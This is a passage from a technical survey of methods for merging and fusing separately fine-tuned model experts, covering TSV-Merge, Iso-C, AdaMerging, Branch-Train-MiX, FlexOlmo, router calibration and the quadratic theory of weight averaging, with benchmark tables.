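2. With T experts, keep only the strongest 1/T of each expert's directions.
3. Place all the output directions side by side in one matrix U and all the input directions in another, V, with their strengths in Σ.
4. Replace U and V by the closest matrices whose columns are all perpendicular.
5. Multiply U, Σ and Vᵀ together again, scale the result and add it to the base model.

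The second step leaves enough room for the fourth to make the experts' directions perpendicular. A space with 768 dimensions holds at most 768 perpendicular directions, so eight experts can have 96 each. In the fourth step, two directions 60 degrees apart would each turn 15 degrees away from the other. This makes every expert's change slightly wrong, but the changes no longer overlap. The fourth step also separates directions that overlap because two experts learned the same useful thing.

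Iso-C, by Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, keeps the shared directions and evens out their strengths. It adds the experts' changes, decomposes the sum into UΣVᵀ and replaces every strength by the average strength σ̄:

Δ(merged) = σ̄UVᵀ

Iso-C sums the experts' changes and sets the strength of every direction in the sum to the average, so strengths of 6, 2 and 1 would all become 3. Marczak and colleagues found that a few strong directions dominate the plain sum, and that these mostly serve groups of related tasks, such as recognising digits. Tasks with no close relatives, such as recognising textures or car models, overlapped less with those directions and gained less from the merge. Across the eight image tasks, the overlap between an expert's change and the main directions of the sum correlated at 0.88 with the share of the expert's improvement that survived.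 A variant called Iso-CTS replaces the weakest fifth of the shared directions, which contribute little, with directions specific to single tasks.

Their comparison gives average accuracy in percent on the image tasks.

| Method | Smaller CLIP, 8 tasks | Smaller CLIP, 20 tasks | Larger CLIP, 8 tasks | Larger CLIP, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 70.8 | 60.5 | 84.9 | 74.0 |
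| TIES | 75.1 | 63.4 | 86.9 | 75.7 |
| TSV-Merge | 85.9 | 77.1 | 93.0 | 87.7 |
| Iso-C | 86.3 | 75.5 | 94.2 | 87.6 |
| Iso-CTS | 86.2 | 78.1 | 94.7 | 90.1 |
| Separate experts | 92.8 | 91.3 | 95.8 | 94.7 |

With 20 tasks and the smaller model, TIES kept about a fifth of the experts' improvement over the base model, and TSV-Merge kept about three fifths. These methods need no training data, only some validation examples to set the overall scale. The test is fairly easy because each task keeps its own list of possible answers and the system is told which task an image belongs to.

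Xia reran the methods on another set of eight CLIP experts and found the same gap: DARE reached 74.9%, TIES 77.6%, and TSV-Merge and Iso-C about 87.2% each. Xia's own method, which removes the part of each task vector that lies in the other experts' strongest input directions, reached 89.5%. On eight text tasks with the language model RoBERTa, however, it scored only 31.4, against 59.7 for task arithmetic. Part of that gap came from scaling, since Xia's method used the full, unscaled sum of the task vectors, and task arithmetic scored only 39.8 when it did the same. The rest of the gap is unexplained. The experts' directions overlapped slightly less in the language model than in the image models, so we cannot predict from overlap alone whether removing it will help.

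### Learning the coefficients from unlabelled examples

The merging coefficients can also vary by expert and by layer. That makes far too many combinations to try one by one, and even the evolutionary searches that Crisostomi describes need validation scores to guide them. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) learns the coefficients by gradient descent from inputs without labels, leaving the base model and the task vectors unchanged. Without labels it cannot measure the loss, so it minimises the entropy of the merged model's predictions, −Σ p log p, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Yang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy also tended to have lower loss. On the eight image tasks with the smaller CLIP model, AdaMerging reached 80.1%, compared with 69.1% for task arithmetic and 88.9% for joint training. The method needs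 inputs from every task, and Yang and colleagues took theirs from the test set.

Minimising entropy can also make a model more confident in wrong answers. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) merged five Llama 3.1 experts with 8 billion weights each. On a test of following instructions, the expert trained for it scored 60.8, the model merged with task arithmetic scored 48.8, and the model merged with AdaMerging scored 18.1. The researchers suggest that AdaMerging, which minimises entropy, reinforced errors that interference had already introduced.

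Expert Merging, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Merging*, gives the coefficients a better target. On inputs from domain k, the merged model should behave like expert k, so the method minimises

Lₖ = Σℓ ‖hℓ(merged) − hℓ(expert k)‖² + KL(pₖ ‖ p(merged))

where h is a layer's output, p is the distribution over next tokens (softened in both models) and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Users can give one domain's loss more weight than another's, and a penalty keeps the coefficients close to their starting values. There are so few coefficients to fit that five to ten unlabelled examples per domain are enough. All the experts must be available during fitting, since they supply the targets.

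Zhang and colleagues tested the method on InternVL2.5, a model with a billion weights that handles images and text, using five experts for skills such as reading charts and solving geometry problems. A version that splits the most important layers into chunks, each with its own coefficient, averaged 58.45, compared with 56.96 for the best earlier merging method and 57.66 for joint training. Most of the advantage came from tests of locating a described object in an image. Joint training still scored higher on some tests of reading text in images.

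### Adapting the experts before merging

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't limit how an expert's weight changes affect its processing of inputs from other domains. When Ramesh and colleagues added the task vectors of seven other image experts at full strength to a CLIP expert for reading house numbers, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%.

Their method, Resolving Interference, trains each expert a little further before the merge. The expert starts from its own task vector and minimises two losses:

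L = KL(original expert ‖ adapted expert) on its own task + λ · KL(base model ‖ adapted expert) on the other tasks

The first term preserves what the expert learned. The second makes the expert behave like the base model on everything else, so its task vector has little effect there. Any merging method can then combine the adapted experts. When Ramesh and colleagues repeated the house-number test with seven adapted task vectors, the expert kept 94.9% accuracy.

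The gains vary widely between methods. With 20 image tasks and the smaller CLIP model, adaptation raised TSV-Merge from 76.6% to 82.1% but left Iso-CTS at 77.7%. For the five Llama experts, the average score rose from 65.1 to 66.9 with task arithmetic, from 66.0 to 67.2 with TSV-Merge and from 58.4 to 68.9 with AdaMerging. The separate experts, each tested in its own domain, averaged 66.5. More than three quarters of AdaMerging's lead over them came from one safety test, where the merged model scored 93.7 and the safety expert 84.6. The merged model still scored slightly below the experts on following instructions and on multilingual reasoning.

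Resolving Interference needs no labels, and adapting one language expert took 500 training steps on a single processor. But each expert needs inputs from all the other experts' domains, which a hospital may be unable to share even without labels. Ramesh and colleagues used test inputs in their main experiments. With TSV-Merge on eight image tasks, the method gained 3.3 points using test inputs and 2.6 points using validation inputs. Using unrelated photographs gained 1.6 to 1.8 points, but they work only when each task keeps its own output layer, as in the image tests. Language experts share one output layer, so they need text from the other experts' domains.

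## Fusing experts into a mixture-of-experts model

Every merging method described so far produces a single value for each weight. When a medical expert raises a weight and a legal expert lowers it, the merged value has to be a compromise or favour one of them. A mixture-of-experts model can keep both versions, because it holds several copies of part of the network and selects which to use for each token.

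### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention block, which lets a token draw information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward blocks side by side and a small router that decides which of them process a token. For a token represented by a list of numbers x, the layer computes

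y = g₁(x) · FF₁(x) + g₂(x) · FF₂(x) + … + gₙ(x) · FFₙ(x), where g(x) = softmax(top-k(Wx))

The router is the matrix W, with one row per block, so Wx gives each block a score. Top-k keeps the k highest scores. The softmax raises e to each remaining score and divides by the total, giving positive shares that sum to one. With scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 and −1.0 and k = 2, the first two blocks get shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the network skips the other two. Every layer has its own router, so a token can use different blocks in different layers.

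Researchers also call these parallel blocks "experts", although they need not match any domain in a model trained as a mixture from the start. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) note in *Branch-Train-MiX* that such models tend to use their blocks about equally across domains. In fusion, each separately trained expert supplies one block to every layer.

*REAP the Experts* gives the reason for keeping the blocks apart. *REAP the Experts* (2025) is about shrinking mixture-of-experts models, and one way to do that is to average two blocks into one. Suppose the router gives the first block a share r(x) and the second block the rest. An averaged block has to use one fixed share α for every token, so its error is

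(r(x) − α) · (FF₁(x) − FF₂(x))

This error is zero for every token only if the router's share is the same for all tokens or the two blocks produce the same output. If the router sends all medical tokens to the first block and all legal tokens to the second, and there are equal numbers of each, the best α is 0.5, and every token's output is wrong by half the difference between the two blocks' outputs. The calculation assumes that averaging two blocks' weights also averages their outputs, which is only roughly true.

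Keeping the experts' feed-forward blocks separate takes more memory than merging them. The counts in *Branch-Train-MiX* imply that these blocks hold about 4.3 billion of the 6.7 billion weights in the smallest Llama 2 model. Fusing four such models gives 19.7 billion weights, compared with 6.7 billion if they are merged and about 27 billion if they are kept as four models. Running the fused model takes less computation than its size suggests, because each token uses 11.1 billion weights with two blocks active per layer and 6.7 billion with one. Some designs use smaller blocks. Song and Zheng describe mixtures whose experts are LoRA adapters, and *FlexMoRE* (2026) combines at least one full-size block with low-rank blocks whose ranks can differ.

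### Branch-Train-MiX

Sukhbaatar and colleagues, at Meta, built their fused model in four steps:

1. Copy the base model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, three times.
2. Train the copies separately, on 201 billion tokens of maths, 210 billion of code and 42 billion of Wikipedia.
3. Put the feed-forward blocks of the three experts and the original base model side by side in every layer, average all the other weights, including attention, and add untrained routers.
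4. Train the whole fused model on a mixture of all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

Separate training saves computing time because the machines training different experts don't have to exchange updates. The researchers averaged the attention weights because they assumed that attention is less specialised by domain than the feed-forward blocks.

They compared the result with several alternatives. One was an ordinary model trained jointly on the same data. Another was sparse upcycling, which jointly trains a mixture-of-experts model whose blocks all start as copies of the base model's block. A third, Branch-Train-Merge, keeps the experts as separate models and averages the predictions of the two whose training data best match the question. Scores are percentages, and the last column is the mean of twelve tests, five of them on reasoning. MMLU consists of exam questions on many subjects.

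| Model | Maths | Code | Knowledge | MMLU | Mean of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 46.1 | 40.7 |
| Each expert on its own domain | 29.2 | 36.0 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Joint training, ordinary model | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 49.8 | 44.5 |
| Joint training, mixture of experts | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 51.1 | 46.3 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
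| Branch-Train-MiX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.9 |

The fused model kept about nine tenths of the maths and code experts' gains over the base model and slightly beat the Wikipedia expert on knowledge. The ordinary jointly trained model did much worse on maths and code, but it used fewer weights per token. A version of Branch-Train-MiX with one active block, which uses as many weights per token as the ordinary model, still averaged 47.3.

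Branch-Train-MiX's lead over a jointly trained mixture is smaller than in the table. The table compares models trained on the same data, but joint training takes more computing per token. With about the same amount of computing, the jointly trained mixture scored 47.3 after 252 billion tokens, and Branch-Train-MiX scored 47.9 after 533 billion. Separate training therefore allowed about twice as much data, for a gain of 0.6 points.

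A shorter experiment showed that the fused model stores its domain knowledge in the experts' feed-forward blocks, which had learned what they needed before the fusion. When the researchers froze these blocks in the last step, so that only the routers and the averaged weights could change, the model scored 34.7 on five tests, against 34.6 with the blocks free to change. The last step mostly repaired the averaged weights and trained the routers. It uses all the experts' data in one place, so a hospital that cannot share its records could not use the method.

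### FlexOlmo

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes the joint step. It starts with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner builds a small mixture with two feed-forward blocks per layer, both copied from the public model. The owner freezes one block in each layer, along with the attention weights and all other shared weights, and trains the other block on private data. Since no owner changes the shared weights, they don't need averaging at the end, and each private block has learned to work alongside the same public block.

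The router is also built without joint training. Each row of W belongs to one block, so each owner can make a row independently. The owner runs a sample of their documents through an existing embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers, and averages the results to get the row's starting value. The owner then trains this row together with the private block. Fusing the experts means stacking the rows and placing the blocks side by side.

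This leaves one gap, because training compares each private block only with the public one and never with the other private blocks. Shi and colleagues added a negative number bᵢ to each private block's score, so that the block wins over the public one only if

rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_public · x

The higher bar makes a block less likely to receive tokens that another owner's block would handle better. If the owners are willing, they can also tune the routers on public documents that a classifier has picked out as similar to their private data.

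In the first experiment, the researchers fused the public model with experts in maths, code and educational text. For comparison, they averaged ordinary experts trained on the same data, and also used Branch-Train-MiX to combine them, with only public data in its last step.

| Model | Maths | Code | Mean of eight test categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Maths expert | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
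| Code expert | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Plain average of the weights | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, last step on public data | 16.8 | 6.4 | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 51.5 | 18.2 | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Joint mixture, same compute, half the data | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Joint mixture, all the data, twice the compute | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

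FlexOlmo kept all of the maths expert's ability but lost about a quarter of the code expert's improvement. Averaging the weights kept less than a quarter of the maths improvement. Keeping the data apart lowered the average score by 3.7 points compared with joint training on all the data, although the jointly trained model also took twice as much computing to train. When the researchers trained the experts without the frozen public block beside them, the fused model's maths score fell to 19.3 and its mean score to 38.8.

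The full model has eight blocks per layer, one public and seven private, and 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for each token. It averaged 52.4 on a larger set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for Branch-Train-Merge. It beat the news expert at writing news (80.7 against 77.7) but did worse than the creative writing expert at poems (62.2 against 67.5) and the maths expert at maths (48.5 against 53.1). Router tuning caused most of the gap in maths, since the model scored 52.1 without it.

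Dropping a block and its router row removes an owner's data from the model. When the researchers removed the news block, news writing got worse and other tasks barely changed. Sharing a block reveals a little of the data it was trained on. Given the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths data, the maths expert continued with a near copy for 1.6% of the documents, FlexOlmo for 0.7% and a public model that had never seen the data for 0.1%. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend training the block with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one document can affect the weights.

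A further test compared the released OLMo 2 with a fused model made by adding maths and code blocks to a stronger model. Both had the same starting point and equal training compute. The fused model averaged 52.8 against OLMo 2's 49.8, but needed 2.5 times as much computation to run.

### Extending a finished chat model

FlexOlmo's experts learned from plain text, but a chat model goes through further training to follow instructions and use tools. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started with a finished chat model of 7 billion weights and added experts in maths, code, tool use and safety in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. As in FlexOlmo, each expert trains next to a frozen copy of the original feed-forward blocks.

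The maths and code experts trained first on large amounts of text from their domains (mid-training), then on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The tool use and safety experts had only supervised fine-tuning.

Freezing all the shared weights, as FlexOlmo does, was too strict. Tool use depends on special tokens that mark a call to a program. An expert with frozen token embeddings scored 20.3 on tool use, against 46.4 when the embeddings and the output layer could change. Reinforcement learning on maths made no progress with the shared weights frozen. The researchers therefore unfroze more of the shared weights at each stage but kept the original feed-forward blocks frozen throughout. At the end they averaged the shared weights of the four experts, froze everything except the routers, and trained the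 routers on 5% of the example answers from all domains.

The researchers compared this with retraining a single model on everything, with and without mid-training, and with averaging the weights of ordinary experts. Their version of Branch-Train-MiX fused five models trained without a shared frozen block.

| Model | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat | Mean of seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
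| Original chat model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 | 31.3 |
| Each expert on its own domain | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 94.6 | – | – |
| Fused model | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 | 49.1 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 | 47.8 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 | 50.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 | 46.7 |
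| Weight averaging without mid-training | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 | 36.9 |
| Weight averaging with mid-training | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The fused model stayed within a point of each expert in that expert's own domain. Full retraining was better overall, almost entirely because it did better on code. Averaging the experts' weights produced a nearly unusable model when the experts had gone through mid-training, probably because the longer training had moved those weights too far apart.

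The chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7. Most of that loss happened before the fusion, since the separate experts scored between 38.1 and 42.5. Mixing general examples into each expert's training limited the loss. After supervised fine-tuning, a maths expert trained only on maths examples scored 15.7 on chat, compared with 40.9 for one trained on both maths and general examples.

The fused model also takes less compute to update. Replacing the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than two points. Updating a single model would mean retraining it on the data for every domain.

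### Where fused models still lose knowledge

#### Averaged attention weights

Branch-Train-MiX keeps the experts' feed-forward blocks separate but averages their attention weights, which can still interfere. In *MergeME*, Zhou, Karamanolakis and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that attention is less specialised. They trained maths and code experts from a base model with a billion weights and compared the experts' task vectors layer by layer. The vectors had low cosine similarity in both the attention weights and the feed-forward blocks. They also point out a mismatch between the averaged attention, which carries changes from all the experts, and the feed-forward stage, which uses only the blocks the router picks.

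Replacing the plain average of the shared weights with DARE or TIES helped a little. After the same joint fine-tuning, the mean score over six tests was 11.7 with averaging, 12.5 with TIES and 12.9 with DARE. The best single expert scored 9.3, and a mixture trained jointly on all the data scored 16.1 but took much more compute to train. The differences are small and the models are very weak, solving fewer than 15% of the problems on most of the tests.

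The attention weights can stay separate too. In Branch-Train-Stitch, one of the methods in the software library *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025), every expert stays whole and frozen, and small trained layers pass information between the experts and the base model. However, all the complete models have to fit in memory.

*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) also kept the experts whole and trained a router to mix their output scores, so the system is closer to a routed ensemble than to a single fused model. With experts in code, science and fiction, each with 410 million parameters, the router gave more than 99.9% of the weight to the right expert. The mean loss over the three domains was 2.218, practically the same as always picking the right expert. The best single expert had a loss of 2.404, averaging the experts' parameters gave 2.486, and one jointly trained model of the same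 size reached 2.229. But the fused system runs all three experts for every token, and a jointly trained model with 3.5 times as many parameters did better.

Kumaresan also found that the gain over the best single expert grew with how much each expert had improved on the base model in its own domain. Across six settings, the best-fitting line was

gain (%) = 0.82 × improvement (%) − 2.72

Much of this follows from comparing the fused model with the best single expert. If the router always picks the right expert, the fused model benefits from every expert's improvement, while the best single expert benefits from little more than its own. The gap between them therefore widens as the experts improve in their separate domains.

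#### Tokens sent to the wrong block

A fused model can contain the right knowledge and still fail to use it. In Branch-Train-MiX, routers trained without any correction relied on the maths block and nearly ignored the code block. A block that receives no tokens also receives no training signal, so it cannot recover. Sukhbaatar and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that is lowest when the router uses all blocks equally:

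penalty = αN · (u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ)

Here N is the number of blocks, uᵢ is the average share that block i receives, pᵢ is the average share it would receive if the router kept all the scores, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty brought the code block back into use and raised the score on HumanEval, the programming test, from 19.5 to 27.4, but the score on GSM8K, the school maths test, fell from 34.6 to 29.8. The experts were the same in both cases, and the routing determined how much of their knowledge reached the answers.

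Routers matter even more if the fused model gets no further training. Zhou and colleagues tried replacing the router with a rule that runs the experts on the question and picks those with the lowest perplexity, on the theory that an expert has lower perplexity on text from its own domain. With separate attention weights, this averaged 8.1 on their six tests, compared with 7.5 for the base model and 9.3 for the best single expert. The rule gave the maths expert the largest share of the maths questions, but it also gave that expert a larger share than the code expert on both programming tests, 44% to 22% on one and 45% to 43% on the other.

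Using more blocks per token reduces the risk of leaving out the right one. Morrison and colleagues' model has five blocks per layer. With four active, it averaged 48.2, almost as good as with all five. With three active, its maths score fell from 56.2 to 19.5 and its code score from 49.9 to 16.5. Activating four of five blocks loses most of the speed that a mixture of experts should provide, and Morrison and colleagues name better routing as a goal for later work. FlexOlmo needed four of its eight blocks, and activating more did not improve its MMLU score.

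### Experts with different ancestors

All these methods assume that the experts began as copies of one base model, but *Symphony-MoE* (Wang, Peng and Yu, 2025) fused four experts from three models in the Qwen family. The general and maths experts came from Qwen2.5, the code expert from Qwen2.5-Coder, and the science expert from the older Qwen2. The models have the same architecture but different training histories.

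The fused model was built in two stages. The first stage reordered the neurons in each expert's feed-forward blocks to match the general expert's, by running the same text through both models and pairing neurons that responded alike. It also combined the attention weights by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of weights rather than a straight line and so avoids shrinking them. The second stage trained the fused model on text from all the domains.

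With four experts of 1.5 billion weights each, the fused model averaged 44.1 on five tests, compared with 41.0 for the general expert, the best of the four. The code expert still scored slightly higher on HumanEval, at 43.4 against 42.4. Plain averaging of the attention weights reduced the mean to 37.3, which is more evidence that averaging them can lose knowledge.

The researchers attribute the largest effect to neuron matching, since the mean fell to 33.9 without it. This is hard to explain, because reordering a block's neurons leaves its output unchanged. If the router mixes the outputs of whole blocks, as in their formula, the fused model should behave the same with or without the matching. Order would matter if the model could combine the first half of one block with the second half of another, as in MixtureKit, which gives each weight matrix in a block its own router.

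Experts with different architectures can't share attention weights, so Zhou and colleagues keep each expert whole and place small trained layers before and after it to translate between the different sizes of internal representation. The router sends a whole passage to the chosen experts, because attention is computed over all its tokens. The team fused a maths expert based on another small model, TinyLlama, with three models built on their own base model. After joint fine-tuning, the fused model scored 13.3 on average, compared with 10.4 for the TinyLlama expert alone.

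### Merging models that are already mixtures

Models that are already mixtures of experts, like those merged into the TNG Chimera models, can be merged by averaging their corresponding blocks and their routers. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) points out that reordering a mixture's blocks, along with their router rows, doesn't change what the model does. Block 1 of one model may therefore not correspond to block 1 of another, so two independently trained mixtures need their blocks matched before averaging, and then the neurons inside each matched pair. Mixtures fine-tuned from a common base model already have their blocks in the same order, but their routers can still cause trouble.

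Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Merging Breaks Routing*, merged two copies of the 16-layer mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, one fine-tuned for maths and the other for code. They used WUDI, which adjusts the merged weights to reduce interference, and checked which blocks processed each token. The merged model's choice of blocks differed from the original model's in 50.11% of cases, and 99.98% of tokens had a changed choice in at least one layer.

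Small changes in the router's scores can produce these differences because top-k selection drops every block outside the top k. Suppose that, for a maths token, the maths model gives two blocks scores of 3.0 and 2.9, and the code model gives them 1.0 and 1.2. Averaging the routers gives 2.0 and 2.05. If only one block can be active, the token now goes to the second block instead of the first. Training with a penalty for uneven use of blocks makes such close scores common.

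To test whether the routers caused the performance loss, the researchers swapped them between the merged and original models. The merged model recovered much of its lost performance with the original router, and the original model performed worse with the merged router.

Their remedy, Hessian-Aware Router Calibration (HARC), leaves the merged blocks alone and recalculates only the routers. It looks for router weights that give each domain's tokens nearly the same shares as that domain's original router did. The difference between the two sets of shares is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is approximately

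KL(rᵢ ‖ r) ≈ ½ (z − zᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (z − zᵢ), where Hᵢ = diag(rᵢ) − rᵢrᵢᵀ

Here zᵢ and rᵢ are the scores and shares from expert i's router, and z and r are those from the merged router. The matrix Hᵢ gives more importance to the blocks that the expert uses and accounts for how raising one block's share lowers the others'. With this approximation, the best router is a weighted average of the original routers, and calculating it requires sample text from each domain but no training. This is similar to Fisher merging, which also weights by importance but treats each parameter separately.

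The gains from calibration were small. The separate experts, each tested on its own domain, averaged 40.1 across two maths and two programming tests. Calibration raised the WUDI merge from 38.1 to 39.0, recovering a little under half of the loss from merging, and raised plain averaging from 34.4 to 34.9. Across six merging methods, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 points. With a third expert trained for chat, calibration raised the WUDI merge from 42.8 to 43.4, while the separate experts averaged 47.0.

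The WUDI merge lost only two points even though half of its block choices had changed, so many of those changes must have been harmless. Plain averaging lost more than five points, and calibration recovered only half a point, so most of the loss probably came from the averaged blocks and other weights. Code scores fell most. Plain averaging lowered the score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of the programming test, from 33.5 to 20.3, and calibration raised it only to 20.7.

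Calibration took 36 minutes for all 16 layers, compared with under five minutes for methods that use no data. Routing errors grew towards the later layers, and recalculating only the last four took nine minutes and gave about a third of the gain. Calibrating on ordinary web text instead of maths and code prompts still gave 42% of the gain, which would help someone who has the merged models but not the data they were trained on.

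## Theory: when averaging weights lowers the loss and when it cannot

Near a minimum, a smooth loss function is roughly quadratic, and for a quadratic function the effect of averaging weights has an exact formula. The formula explains why a model soup can beat the models that went into it, and how a merge of experts on different tasks can beat the average expert but still do worse than each expert in its own domain.

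### The gain from averaging

Take a single weight θ whose best value is θ*, and suppose the loss is quadratic:

L(θ) = L(θ*) + ½h(θ − θ*)²

The number h is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the optimum. Now take several experts with weights θᵢ and let θ̄ be their average. The mean of the experts' squared distances from θ* equals the squared distance of θ̄ from θ* plus the variance of the experts around θ̄. Multiplying both sides by ½h gives

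mean of L(θᵢ) − L(θ̄) = ½h · Var(θᵢ)

The weights of a real network interact, but any quadratic bowl has a set of perpendicular directions along which the loss curves independently. They are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and the curvatures h₁, h₂ and so on are its eigenvalues. The gains along these directions add up:

mean of L(θᵢ) − L(θ̄) = ½(h₁Var₁ + h₂Var₂ + …)

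*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (Choi and Kim, 2026) uses this identity to analyse merges of language models. Where the loss surface is bowl-shaped, no curvature is negative, so the averaged model never has a higher loss than the mean of the experts' losses.

Suppose the loss has curvature 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the optimum is at (0, 0), and the experts are at (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Each expert has a loss of ½(4 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 2.5. Their average is (0, 1), with a loss of 0.5. The gain of 2 comes entirely from the first direction, where the experts differ with a variance of 1. In the second direction they have the same error, which averaging does not change. If they differed only in the flatter direction, at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average would have a loss of 2 and the gain would be 0.5.

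A large gain does not imply a good merged model. If the experts are instead at (3, 1) and (−3, 1), each has a loss of 18.5. Their average is still (0, 1), with a loss of 0.5, so the gain rises from 2 to 18 only because the experts are worse.

The left side of the identity is the negative of the loss barrier from the first section, evaluated at the average of the models. Two experts with a barrier between them are therefore not in the same bowl, and the formula does not apply to them. Even inside one low-loss region, the loss is only approximately quadratic. Choi and Kim bound the approximation error by a term that grows with the cube of the experts' distance from a reference point in the region. Halving all the distances cuts the gain to a quarter and this bound to an eighth, so the formula is most reliable for experts close to that point.

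Choi and Kim fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion weights that handles images and text, on different groups of tasks. They found no loss barrier between any pair of these experts. The experts had losses of 2.31, 1.99, 2.47 and 2.05, and the merged model had a loss of 1.97, which is 0.23 below the experts' mean but only 0.02 below the best expert.

### Tasks with different optima

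The identity holds for one loss function at a time. When the experts were trained on different tasks, that function is usually the loss pooled over all the tasks. This pooled loss can fall even if the merged model does worse on each task than that task's own expert.

Suppose tasks A and B depend on the same weight θ, with losses 2(θ − 1)² and 2(θ + 1)². Their optima are at +1 and −1, and both losses have curvature 4. In a second version, each task depends on its own weight. The base model's weights are all zero.

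| Model | Weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One shared weight* | | | | |
| Expert A | +1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Expert B | −1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *A separate weight for each task* | | | | |
| Expert A | (+1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Expert B | (0, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | (+0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of task vectors | (+1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

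With one shared weight, the averaged model's loss is 2 lower than the experts' average loss, as the identity predicts. However, its loss on each task is 2, while that task's expert has zero loss. Joint training would also set the weight to zero, which minimizes the pooled loss. This loss comes from the conflict between the tasks, not from merging, since no single value suits both. If each task depends on its own weight, there is no conflict and adding the task vectors loses nothing, but averaging still raises the loss because it halves both changes.

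Joint training and averaging agree in the shared-weight case because the two curvatures are equal. When they differ, joint training settles closer to the optimum of the task with the higher curvature, where a given error costs more. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, give the general result for two quadratic losses with Hessians H_A and H_B, when a share w of the training data belongs to task A:

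θ(joint) = (wH_A + (1 − w)H_B)⁻¹ (wH_Aθ_A + (1 − w)H_Bθ_B)

If task A has curvature 4 and task B only 1, with the same optima and equal amounts of data, joint training ends at 0.6 with a mean loss of 0.8. The plain average stays at zero with a mean loss of 1.25. Merging coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 would give 0.6, but another weight may have the curvatures reversed and need 0.2 and 0.8, so no single pair of coefficients suits both. Fisher merging approximates the formula separately for each weight, using the Fisher information in place of the curvature.

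Zangooei and colleagues compared merging with joint training on judges, which are models that decide whether a response meets a criterion such as safety or correctness. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to judge single responses, trained a second expert to compare two responses, and trained a third model on both kinds of data. Each comparison paired one of the single responses with a rewritten version that had the opposite verdict. On judging single responses, averaged over six criteria, the jointly trained model scored 90.4, the single-response expert 87.9 and the best merge 86.6. This fits the theory, but the comparison expert scored only 75.9, so every merge moved the single-response expert towards a weaker model. For an earlier judge, Prometheus 2, merging had beaten joint training. Its two datasets were collected separately, and Zangooei and colleagues argue that this favours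 merging because the two experts then make less similar errors.

### Diversity of data, weights and predictions

Researchers often recommend merging "diverse" experts, but experts can differ in their training data, weights or predictions, and one kind of difference does not guarantee another. A network and a copy with its neurons reordered have very different weights but identical predictions. Two experts whose weights differ only along flat directions behave almost alike. Experts trained on two random halves of one dataset share no examples but may still make nearly the same predictions.

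The quadratic identity concerns weights, and only differences along curved directions count in it. An older result concerns predictions. When several models each predict a number and the system uses their average f̄, the squared error splits exactly into two parts:

(f̄ − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − f̄)²

Here y is the true value. The first part is the models' average error and the second is their diversity. *Soft Learning* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for combining different kinds of learning algorithm and credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby. The algebra is the same as before, with predictions in place of weights.

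The following example has two models and a true value of 10.

| Predictions | Average prediction | Average error | Diversity | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 and 18 | 13 | 34 | 25 | 9 |
| 8 and 12 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

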